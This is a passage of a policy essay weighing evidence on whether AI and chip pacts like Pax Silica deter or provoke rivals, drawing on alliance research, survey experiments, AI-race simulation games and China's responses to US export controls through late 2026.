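These findings could be reconciled if an alliance may provoke when it is new and deter once it is established. A treaty that lasts 30 years contributes 30 years of data to a study that counts year by year, so long-standing alliances dominate the average. The ten-year windows instead count the years just after signing. In Benson and Smith's bargaining model, any extra danger also comes around the time an alliance forms. If this is right, the results on new alliances are the better guide to a pact as recent as Pax Silica.

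### When the two sides have a history

Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, used a formal model to work out when a defensive alliance should have each effect. He concluded that both the researchers who argue that alliances deter and those who argue that they provoke had included cases that can't show which effect is more common. When he reanalysed both groups' data, he found signs that alliances provoke only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. He calls the evidence suggestive, which is about right for a pattern found by reanalysing old data.

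One explanation follows from the earlier arithmetic about beliefs. An alliance can change what an undecided state thinks of the members' intentions, but an old enemy already believed they were hostile and learns mainly that the members are more likely to fight together.

Huang's master's thesis suggests the opposite. It covers 199 states from 1960 to 2000 and measures how many separate, dependable routes to outside help each state has. A one-standard-deviation increase in this backup is associated with about a 23% higher yearly risk of a dispute, but only if at least one of the treaties involves deep commitments. Huang attributes 88% of the association to entrenched rivalries, where Morrow would expect alliances to deter. However, the two studies measure different things, since having backup from several allies is not the same as having an alliance at all. Huang also notes that backup is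 most common where tensions are already high, so rivalry may be producing both the treaties and the disputes. For both reasons, the thesis does little to undermine Morrow's result.

### Threats come before treaties

States usually look for allies because they feel threatened, which complicates every comparison described so far. Suppose a state normally has a 5% chance of facing a dispute each year. Its neighbour turns hostile, raising the chance to 10%, and the state signs a defence pact that lowers it to 8%. A researcher who compares the peaceful years with the years after signing sees the risk rise from 5% to 8% and wrongly concludes that the pact provoked the neighbour. Comparing the state with an average state that has no pact leads to the same mistake. The researcher would have to compare it with an equally threatened state that did not sign to see that the pact cut the risk by a fifth.

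Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this problem but acknowledge that they did not fully solve it, so they cannot say that alliances cause conflict.

The error can also make alliances look better at deterring attacks than they are. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, notes that researchers can measure a neighbour's strength and distance but not its intentions. If a state signs a pact against a strong neighbour that never meant to attack, researchers may wrongly credit the pact for the peace. States may also form alliances only where they expect them to work.

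Campbell tried to remove both errors by modelling the decision to ally and the outbreak of disputes together, using Johnson and Leeds's data for 1816 to 2000. This method needs a variable that makes a state more likely to have an alliance but does not otherwise affect whether it is attacked, and he chose infant mortality. A government under pressure to spend more on public health may rely on allies to save on defence, while a potential attacker has no obvious reason to consider infant mortality when choosing a target. He also controlled for income and recent civil war, because infant mortality might affect the risk of attack through them. With these adjustments, alliances neither deterred nor provoked disputes.

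This null result is a useful check, but I would not call it the last word.

Campbell's correction assumes that infant mortality is linked to conflict only through alliances, but a badly governed state could tempt an attacker in ways that income and civil war do not capture. In Campbell's best-fitting model, the unmeasured factors that make an alliance more likely also make an attack more likely. Correcting for them should normally make alliances look better at deterring attacks, yet, puzzlingly, the deterrent effect that Johnson and Leeds found disappears. Other differences between the two models may explain this. The average effect could also be zero because alliances deter old enemies and provoke new ones, as Morrow's reanalysis suggests.

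### Disputes and wars

Most disputes never become wars, and a pact can affect the two differently. Suppose ten states are considering a challenge. Eight are half-hearted, and two are determined to fight if necessary. Without a pact, all ten start disputes and two of these become wars. With a pact, four of the half-hearted states drop out, leaving six disputes and the same two wars. The pact has prevented no wars, and it may appear to have made escalation more likely, because the share of disputes that become wars has risen from a fifth to a third. This could explain why Kenwick and colleagues found fewer disputes but no fewer wars after 1945.

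Weak pacts may lead to war less often than people fear. In the game-theoretic model in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford, 2022), a challenger is more likely to start a dispute with members of an unreliable alliance, but those members tend to make concessions rather than risk war because they know their allies may not come. A loosely worded AI pact might likewise invite pressure on its smaller members and lead them to make concessions.

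### What carries over to AI

The alliance studies measure threats and uses of force, so they are most relevant to whether a rival would sabotage or attack a pact's members. They cannot show whether it would race. A state that gives up a planned invasion but doubles its arms budget counts as deterred in these data. Outcomes would also be hard to record in a similar study of AI, because a laboratory can start a larger training run or move its best engineers to a new project without outsiders finding out, whereas warships and troop movements are hard to hide.

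AI pacts also commit their members to much less than alliances do. Pax Silica's declaration, for example, contains no commitment to fight for anyone. A closer comparison is the *defence cooperation agreement*, in which two governments arrange joint research, arms sales and military exercises without a duty to defend each other. According to Williams, states have signed more than 2,000 of these since 1980, and Kinne found that they predict peace and arms trade between the signatories. This finding doesn't show how a third state reacts, but the number of agreements would make that a good question to study.

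Benson's results on pacts that let members withhold help are a rough guide to the effects of loose commitments. These pacts had no clear effect on disputes overall, but his estimates imply that minor powers holding them faced about a third fewer non-violent disputes, such as threats and shows of force. Even these pacts offered some prospect of armed help, so a declaration about supply chains would probably do less to deter or provoke a rival's use of force.

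The gains from an AI pact also come in peacetime. A state that leaves NATO's members alone loses little from NATO's existence, because the promise takes effect only if someone attacks. In Benson's data, promises of this kind went with fewer disputes. Members of a pooling pact get better models, more customers and perhaps better weapons whatever the rival does, so the rival cannot avoid the harm by holding back. The evidence for deterrence therefore applies best to a promise of joint retaliation if anyone sabotages a shared data centre, and poorly to the pooling itself.

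### The United States and China

Morrow studied military alliances, not technology pacts, so applying his condition to the United States and China is an inference. The two governments have been at odds over Taiwan for decades and over chips for years, and American alliances in Asia, including the one with Japan, are decades old. If that counts as a recent history of conflict or alliances, a new American-led pact should be more likely to deter China from using force than to provoke it. Beijing would learn little about American intentions from Pax Silica that it did not already believe.

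The inference is weaker if the relevant history is that of AI pacts. These had hardly begun before 2025, so the two sides would have little relevant history, and provocation would be more likely. A Chinese official who had long expected American warships near Taiwan might still be surprised to see a dozen governments organise their mineral and chip supplies without China. Morrow's data cannot show which kind of history matters, because they cover only military pacts.

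Morrow's pattern also suggests that a government that regarded a pact's members as friendly or neutral might react more strongly to being shut out than China would. It would probably react by joining a competing group, since few such governments could threaten the members with force.

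## Experiments on provocation and simulated AI crises

Researchers who compare alliances can rarely tell whether a treaty caused a dispute or an earlier threat caused both. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about a hostile act, so any difference between the groups' answers, apart from chance, comes from hearing about it. But the crisis is imaginary, and respondents are seldom policymakers. In role-playing games, players react to one another as governments and companies do, but when a game includes a pact, nobody replays the same game without it to see what would have changed.

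### Harm that hardens opinion

The attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans far more willing to fight, even though threats and force should make a country give way by making resistance more dangerous. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether harm can have this provoking effect by itself. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that the United States claimed a right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea and that China wanted to restrict its access. Some also read about a recent incident. All then answered questions about how far their country should go to assert its claim.

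| What respondents read | Would use force if necessary | Would accept some economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 40% | 57% |
| China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% | 66% |
| A Chinese plane flies dangerously close but nothing happens | 46% | 58% |
| The same flying ends in a collision and the American pilot dies | 58% | 66% |

After the shooting, the share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some American military deaths rose from 27% to 38%. Only 6% would have pressed the claim regardless of the risk of war, up from 3%, and some of the 64% would have used force only if it did not risk a war.

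People who read about the shooting also rated China as more likely to expand its military presence. Their reaction could therefore have been an ordinary change of belief, like that of a rival who sees an exclusive pact and becomes more confident that its members are hostile. The two versions with dangerous flying separate these explanations, because the Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both and only chance decides whether the planes collide. Respondents' views of China's intentions were about the same in both groups, but support for force was 12 points higher after the collision. The increases in tolerance for deaths and war were smaller and could be due to chance.

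A different group read that an American pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm during routine operations. This death made no detectable difference. A loss seems to harden opinion when a rival inflicts it, even if people don't think worse of the rival's plans. After either deadly encounter with China, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and less to avoiding a costly conflict. There was weaker evidence that they worried about America's reputation.

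The design isolates a cause unusually well, but it tested reactions to a pilot's death rather than to a pact. Dafoe and colleagues concluded from historical cases that incidents seem more provocative when they are public, explicit, intentional, disrespectful and deadly, and when nobody apologises, but their experiment did not test that list. A denial pact has several of these features because it openly and deliberately inflicts a loss, whereas a pooling pact takes nothing directly from the rival. If China lost as many chips to a factory fire as to an embargo, the storm result implies that only the embargo would harden opinion. A chip shortage is much less vivid than a death, however, so the effect would probably be smaller.

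The experiment applies more directly to a rival's attack on a pact. If saboteurs killed a technician at a shared data centre, the members' publics might become more willing to retaliate, even if they had hardly cared about the pact. A rival that expected this would have more reason not to attack. But the members' leaders would also find it harder to keep retaliation small.

### Public opinion in China

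The respondents in that experiment were American, although a pilot study in China gave similar results. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, used evidence from China, including two survey experiments, to study how the public reacts when leaders themselves invoke a foreign provocation. They argue that the public disapproves of such leaders more if they then fail to take tough action, rather than simply rallying behind them. This can happen even when the provocation is exaggerated or long past.

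How a government describes a pact may therefore affect what it does next. If Beijing told its citizens that Pax Silica was an insult to the nation, doing nothing would cause it more political harm at home. The foreign ministry's objection to the San Francisco Declaration was fairly mild, which leaves more room to go ahead with a summit. An angrier protest could make a hostile act more likely.

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston report a survey experiment they ran in China in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The responses suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure to escalate by appealing to China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation, or threatening economic sanctions. A leader who responded to an AI pact with sanctions instead of force would reduce the danger of war, but would still be retaliating against the pact.

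### What senders mean and what receivers read

Signalling theory assumes that senders and receivers understand a signal in the same way. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this in three controlled experiments on sinking costs. He randomly made some senders more resolved than others, and the more resolved senders were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But the receivers did not give way as the senders expected. Members of a pact who have spent heavily on a joint data centre may likewise believe they have deterred a rival that has barely changed its mind.

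In his later experiments on the four kinds of signalling cost, Quek found that for sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one. Credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs did not follow this pattern. These results suggest that adding a few working groups to a declaration would do little to show that the signatories were serious.

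Professional decision-makers respond to costly signals, at least in surveys. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved they thought a state was, and the public's judgement as well. This need not contradict Quek's finding about receivers, because someone can think a sender is determined and still refuse to give way. The politicians also varied a great deal in which signals they believed, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy more than their military or political experience. A change of leader in Beijing or Washington could therefore change how that government reads a rival's existing pact.

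Observers seem to believe signs of hostility more easily than signs of goodwill. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, *Quick on the Draw* found that respondents saw a state mobilising a small part of its army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see a state withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. It also reports that most earlier experiments tested only hostile signals, so there is less evidence about reassurance than about threats.

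Together with Quek's result, this suggests that a gesture requiring little of its members may convince a rival that they are hostile without making it any more convinced that they are serious. An exclusive declaration of this kind could therefore push the rival into a crash programme to build compute without making it any less inclined to sabotage. The two studies differ in their questions and participants, so no single experiment has shown this happening.

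A tendency to discount goodwill would also make such a mistake hard to repair. Opening the pact to everyone later ought to calm the rival, but if the rival ignores the offer, it will go ahead with its crash programme.

Strength makes reassurance harder still. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a hypothetical dispute in which China made a demand, and asked whether China would keep contesting the American military presence even if the United States accepted. Respondents trusted China's assurances less when it was powerful and more when it had a reputation for restraint, and the estimated effect of reputation was at least as large as that of power. Power also makes threats more believable, so members of a successful pooling pact should expect rivals to take their threats more seriously and their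 promises less so. Cebul and colleagues conclude that powerful states have to cultivate a reputation for restraint, but a new coalition has had no time to do this.

None of this evidence comes from a rival government reacting to an AI pact. The surveys mostly describe one state dealing with another over territory or troops, and respondents face no consequences for choosing war.

### How Intelligence Rising works

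Simulated crises come closer to the subject. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, and its designers began developing it in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five were played at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk, and had 20 to 60 participants each. The others usually had 8 to 12. Players included university students and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

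In the basic version, two teams play the governments of the United States and China and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. A team may take two policy actions of its own invention, such as proposing a treaty or blockading a port, and divides its research effort among projects. Teams choose before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens using dice and each team's scores for money and for military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

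Research moves the teams along a "technology tree" towards radically transformative AI, the game's term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to see whether it is safe. Often more than one team reaches this stage on the final turn, and if any of their systems is unsafe, the story ends badly. If, for illustration, each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the story would end well 80% of the time with one deployment, 64% with two and 51% with three. The rules therefore reward players for combining their projects, as long as the combined project is no less safe.

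### Races, blocs and last-minute attacks

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games, states also competed through companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority of games, states competed directly, which usually required them to take over companies. The companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it until the end of the game.

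Blocs typically formed along national lines. Players representing China and a Chinese company spent most turns planning together, though nobody had told them to. The American government team used its early turns to win over American companies, which usually wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. Members of these blocs sometimes pooled their cyber defences against an expected attack, but thieves could still get through if the dice favoured them. Members also attacked together. One example was an American cyber operation, with help from Microsoft, against a secret project at Tencent.

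The pattern closest to provocation came near the end of the games. In quite a few, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing radically transformative AI. Some attacks were cyber operations and others used military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say that running the games has made them much more worried that an AI race could cause a war.

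This result differs from the earlier arithmetic, in which a rival to an AI pact gained more by racing than by sabotage, mostly because the players here had more to lose. The earlier rival expected its chances to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, whereas a player whose opponent is one turn from a decisive technology expects them to fall to almost nothing. By the same formula, waiting is then worth only 0.1, so conflict is worthwhile if it does the player less than 0.5 in damage. The player has also run out of time to race. The game then ends, so the attacker never faces retaliation.

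Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge how much the game's design shapes these results. They built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the races partly reflect that choice. They also made AI progress faster than they expected, although by 2024 that pace looked closer to the truth than their original guesses. Every team belongs to one of two nations, which makes it easy for national blocs to form. In early trials they added teams without advanced AI research, but those teams had little to do and hardly affected the outcome. As a result, no team represents Japan, Australia or the other partners that the United States brought into Pax Silica a year and a half after the last of these games.

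Even the word "often" is based on incomplete records. The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Three of them separately listed the patterns they remembered, then worked together to sort the lists. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with the researcher who led the discussion. The paper gives few counts, and because the games had no control group, counts could not show the effect of a pact. If, for example, the trailing bloc attacked in 40% of games without a pact and 60% of games with one, researchers would need roughly 200 games, half of each kind, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

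Another limitation is that most players came from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for compute led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Both patterns show what educated Westerners expect of China. Those expectations may matter for Western policy, but they are not evidence of how Chinese officials would behave.

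### What became of the agreements

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and defections from those agreements were common. In one game, Microsoft signed a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities until safety research was complete, then secretly continued. Races often led to negotiations on the last turns, but these usually failed because the two governments had no time to find terms that suited both. Hasty agreements often ended in defection, followed by cyberattacks or fighting in the closing minutes.

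The way facilitators test agreements probably encourages defection. They may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect, which reminds players that cheating is an option. They make defection harder if the players put more effort into verification, but at least one team with substantial research resources usually chooses to defect. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Stafford and Trager, pacts hold because a cheat faces years of renewed racing, but the approaching end of the game removes that threat. The games are therefore weak evidence about pacts between parties that expect to keep dealing with each other, though they may be a fair guide to agreements made when one side thinks the race is about to end for good.

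American elections also disrupted agreements in the games. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust, while China kept to its course more consistently. The extent of the damage depended on how players chose to portray the new president, and even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to one of the other. The general problem also exists outside the games, since leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted.

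Agreements sometimes helped. Games in which players paused before reaching the most advanced AI frequently ended better, and the facilitators say that prospects were best when players recognized the danger early, spent years building trust, and signed treaties with strict verification. But players who pause also trust one another, so the pause may not be the only reason those games ended better. Players rarely prioritized auditing laboratories, although secret research was common.

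No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. This result is more surprising than the races because many of the players knew and cared about the danger. Real executives would face greater pressure to release a product, but they would also face lasting consequences.

### Strength, honour and fear

The experiments and the games agree most on how hard it is for a strong party to reassure others. In the games, the side that fell behind feared that the winner would impose its values and end its independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement to protect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states, but they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking it. Cebul and colleagues' respondents had the same doubt about a powerful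 China. A promise of autonomy is most valuable when one side is about to win, but that is also when the other side has the least reason to believe it. Members of a pooling pact would therefore do better to make the promise early and let outsiders check compliance while the race is still close.

The two kinds of study differ on how much relative strength matters to the side that feels wronged. In the East China Sea experiment, half the respondents read that American forces in the area were superior to China's, and half read that they were inferior. The shooting affected respondents' resolve six to ten times as much as this difference in strength did. In the games, the balance of capabilities dominated the later turns, and gaps in cyber or military strength led to attacks. The results differ partly because the respondents read one sentence about the military balance in a limited dispute, while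 the players watched a gap grow for hours and believed it would decide the future.

*Quick on the Draw* and the games also differ on visible military preparations. Respondents in *Quick on the Draw* treated even a small mobilisation as a sign of hostility. In the games, building up military strength, which other teams could see, was less destabilising than building up cyber strength, which teams could often hide. The facilitators think visibility may explain this, though they also note that players saw cyberattacks as breaking fewer norms. Both findings could be true if a public pact alarms a rival, but a secret pact that the rival discovers on the last turn alarms it more and leaves it less time to think.

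The experiments measure anger about harm already done, while the attacks in the games came mostly from fear of losing later. A pact could cause one without the other. A pooling pact that takes nothing from China today might leave the Chinese public calm but still frighten officials who think it will decide who wins the AI race. Those officials could then build data centres and recruit partners without needing to look tough to the public. A denial pact is more likely to cause both anger and fear, and a leader facing both would find a quiet response harder to defend at home.

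## What China did when other states cooperated against it or without it

Outside the games, China has had to respond to real cooperation among its competitors since 2022. It has restricted mineral exports, paid for new chip factories, founded an international organisation and repeatedly protested. Some of these actions were responses to pacts, and others would probably have happened anyway. The order of events rules out a few explanations, and China's earlier plans and its disputes over other matters weaken several more.

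### Chip controls and mineral controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the controls since then as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier AI. The United States acted alone at first, although Dutch and Japanese companies also made machines that China needed. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding, a denial pact. Outsiders could see only its results, the separate rules that Japan and the Netherlands then wrote, neither of which named China.

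| What the United States or its partners did | What China did next | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: the US restricts AI chips and chipmaking machines | Complains to the World Trade Organization | About two months |
| 31 March 2023: Japan announces licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, from July | Opens a security review of the American chipmaker Micron, and in May bars it from critical infrastructure | Same day |
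| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands publishes its rules, effective in September | Announces export licences for gallium and germanium, from August | Three days |
| 17 October 2023: the US tightens its chip rules | Announces export licences for some graphite | Three days |
| 2 December 2024: the US blacklists 140 more companies and institutions, most of them Chinese | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | One day |

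Makers of chips and weapons use gallium and germanium, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. The short gaps in the table suggest retaliation, but officials in Beijing had probably prepared the measures earlier and waited for an occasion, since they can hardly have designed a licensing system for two metals in three days. The Micron review is weaker evidence. China announced it on the same day as the Japanese rules, so those rules cannot have prompted it, although the January understanding might have.

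China's December 2024 ban on exporting the metals to the United States is the clearest case of provocation. It came a day after the American step, and China suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, which it would have had less reason to do if it had imposed the ban to conserve the metals. The ban applied only to the United States, the leader of the coalition, and not to the Netherlands or Japan, neither of which withdrew its own controls.

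Chinese retaliation has also deterred the United States. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October China announced broad licensing requirements for rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their measures for a year. China, the weaker side in chips, thus persuaded the United States to shelve the blacklist extension by showing that it could do expensive damage in return. An unnamed source familiar with the talks told Axios, in *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), that in the months before July 2026 China had again used measures that "seek to deter lawful U.S. national security actions". The source clearly took the American side and did not list the measures, but deterrence is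 a plausible motive.

Beijing has been careful not to promise to give up its leverage over rare earths. After the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, the White House listed rare earths among its supply chain concerns, but China's main account of the meeting did not mention them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### How much of China's chip spending the controls caused

China subsidised chips long before anyone restricted them. Its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have raised about 300 billion, so about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) could be attributed to American controls. Two earlier rounds are far too few to establish a trend, and local governments and companies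 spend a great deal outside the fund. But it would be wrong to count the whole 344 billion as a response to American policy.

Purchases of chipmaking machines allow a better comparison, because factories elsewhere were buying from the same suppliers. SEMI, the machine makers' trade association, put sales in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, a rise of 75% over two years. Sales in the rest of the world fell 15% over the same period, from $79.3 billion to $67.5 billion. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

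Much of this increase was probably an attempt to buy machines before the rules stopped the sales, a nonviolent form of preventive action. China had time to do this because seven months passed between the January understanding and the day the Dutch rules took effect. The increase also had other causes. Chinese factories were buying machines for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly left alone, and a slump in memory chips held down spending elsewhere in 2023. A denial pact that takes effect slowly gives the rival a chance to stock up, as China did here.

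By 2026 Chinese companies had become reluctant to buy Nvidia chips. The H200 was the most advanced one they could buy with a licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. In May, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* had already described an impasse over H200 sales. If the Chinese government had only wanted more compute, it would have encouraged companies to buy everything on offer. Their reluctance makes more sense if the government expected the supply to stop again and preferred to give its own chipmakers the customers. This is the best evidence that the controls changed what China wanted as well as what it could get.

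Trump and Chinese commentators have both said that controls make China build its own chips. Trump told reporters that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators agreed in July that more curbs would only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Both had a motive for saying so, since Trump was defending the sale of older chips and China wants the curbs lifted. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the controls may have both slowed China down and made it try harder, so a count of Chinese factories would overstate how badly the controls backfired.

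### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced a further rule on 15 November, the date of the San Francisco Declaration (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It closes a gap in the earlier controls that often let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres when they could not import them.

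Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think smugglers are likely to divert chips from there to China. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

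The United States made the rule alone, and it will burden several of its partners. The rule requires new licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for some approved companies, and bars Israeli chip designers from a status that would have spared them disruption, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Counting Singapore, the rule affects three of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration that week. An official in Beijing could learn more from the rule than from the declaration, because a government that was only posing would be less willing to lose sales and goodwill by restricting its own partners to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

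China answered both documents within two days. The foreign ministry responded to the declaration by complaining about exclusive groupings, and Sean Tseng of The Epoch Times quotes its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as calling AI "a shared asset of humanity". It responded to the rule by accusing the United States of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law on other countries' trade, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China reacted more sharply to a loss imposed openly and deliberately than to a statement of shared purpose, as one would expect from the East China Sea experiment.

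But threats worded this way are common. When the US ordered its civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI products, the commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In June, after an earlier US move against chip loopholes, it had only urged Washington to correct its practices, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The tone had hardened by November, but the ministry can harden its tone without acting, so what it did next is better evidence.

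China extended the pause on its mineral ban. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, had noted that a deadline on minerals was approaching as Beijing considered its reply. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, the ministry announced that the controls on gallium, germanium and antimony would stay suspended from 28 November to 27 January 2027 (*China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items*, Global Times, 2026). The earlier pause lasted a year, while this one lasts two months. It ends three weeks before the American deadline for existing data centres, so Beijing can reconsider before the rule has its greatest effect. The timing may be a coincidence, since the pause is part of a wider trade truce.

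As of the start of December, China had responded to the new rule with words but no mineral embargo. Fear of tariffs may have deterred it, and it may also have been waiting for the next Trump-Xi meeting, due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither explanation would show that the San Francisco Declaration had held China back.

The declaration probably didn't cause the American rule either. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the controversy that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign that month, according to VOA. Some members of Congress had also been pressing for a rule, and the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued it, had favoured selling chips to China. Chinese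 officials might reasonably have concluded that supporters of tighter controls were winning the argument in Washington, which would matter more to them than a joint statement.

### Retaliation that had other causes

China has punished several members of these coalitions for reasons unrelated to the pacts, so simply counting the punishments would overstate how much the pacts provoked it. Japan signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025, and on 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japanese military users of goods with both civilian and military uses. China's publicly stated reason was a November remark by the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and so allow its forces to fight. China had already discouraged travel to Japan and stopped buying its seafood before Pax Silica existed.

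The Dutch case is harder to classify. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and in October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which alarmed European carmakers. The dispute was over one company's management and ownership. But the United States had just extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Nexperia's parent was listed, so American controls were at least part of the context.

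The latest example is a set of Chinese investment rules that took effect on 1 December 2026, 16 days after the San Francisco Declaration. They let Beijing restrict or ban foreign companies that harm the rights of Chinese investors. Kommersant's *Капитал с поднебесной защитой* (2026) traces the rules to American pressure on particular Chinese owners, including the demand that ByteDance give up control of TikTok's American business, although the timing might suggest a reply to the declaration. On 30 November, the State Department warned American companies that China might freeze their assets. A researcher coding every hostile Chinese act in the month after the declaration would be right to record the rules as provoked by the United States rather than by the pact.

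China also used the minerals as a weapon in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

### Shared compute and Pax Silica

The United States began sharing compute with Gulf partners before it launched Pax Silica. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the Emirates announced an AI data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about what five large nuclear reactors produce. American companies were to run much of it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Emirates joined Pax Silica two months later.

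Pax Silica's membership then grew quickly. VOA names the United States and five partners at the first signing, while the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven states, perhaps including some that signed a little later. By June 2026 members also included the European Union, India, Germany and Kazakhstan, and 35 countries signed a looser declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Later that year, Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

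American officials describe the pact differently to different audiences. The *Pax Silica Declaration* begins with mutual prosperity and technological progress, and the State Department said the initiative did not aim to isolate anyone. Jacob Helberg, the official who leads it, told the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, that Pax Silica was a response to opponents who use dependency "as a leash". He described it as part of a race that America had to win in innovation, market share and supply chains. Chinese officials can read both accounts. Other members may be sincerely defensive while the leader openly competes, and a rival that cannot separate their aims from the leader's will plan for competition.

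The pooling has been less secure than the membership list suggests. The November rule put new licence requirements on the Emirates. According to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. It is unclear whether he meant this literally or how it would apply to campuses already under construction, but an Emirati partner would have reason to worry. This probably made the Gulf projects look less threatening to Beijing. But the remark could also alarm China if it meant that more of the chips would end up in the United States, where no Chinese company could rent them.

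China took no known measure against the Emirates over the campus. China lost nothing directly when the campus was announced, and it buys a great deal of Gulf oil. Its software can also be used in these data centres. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, while keeping its deal with Nvidia. Pooling that spreads American hardware can therefore spread Chinese models too, unless the partners agree not to use them.

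### Did Pax Silica produce a Chinese bloc?

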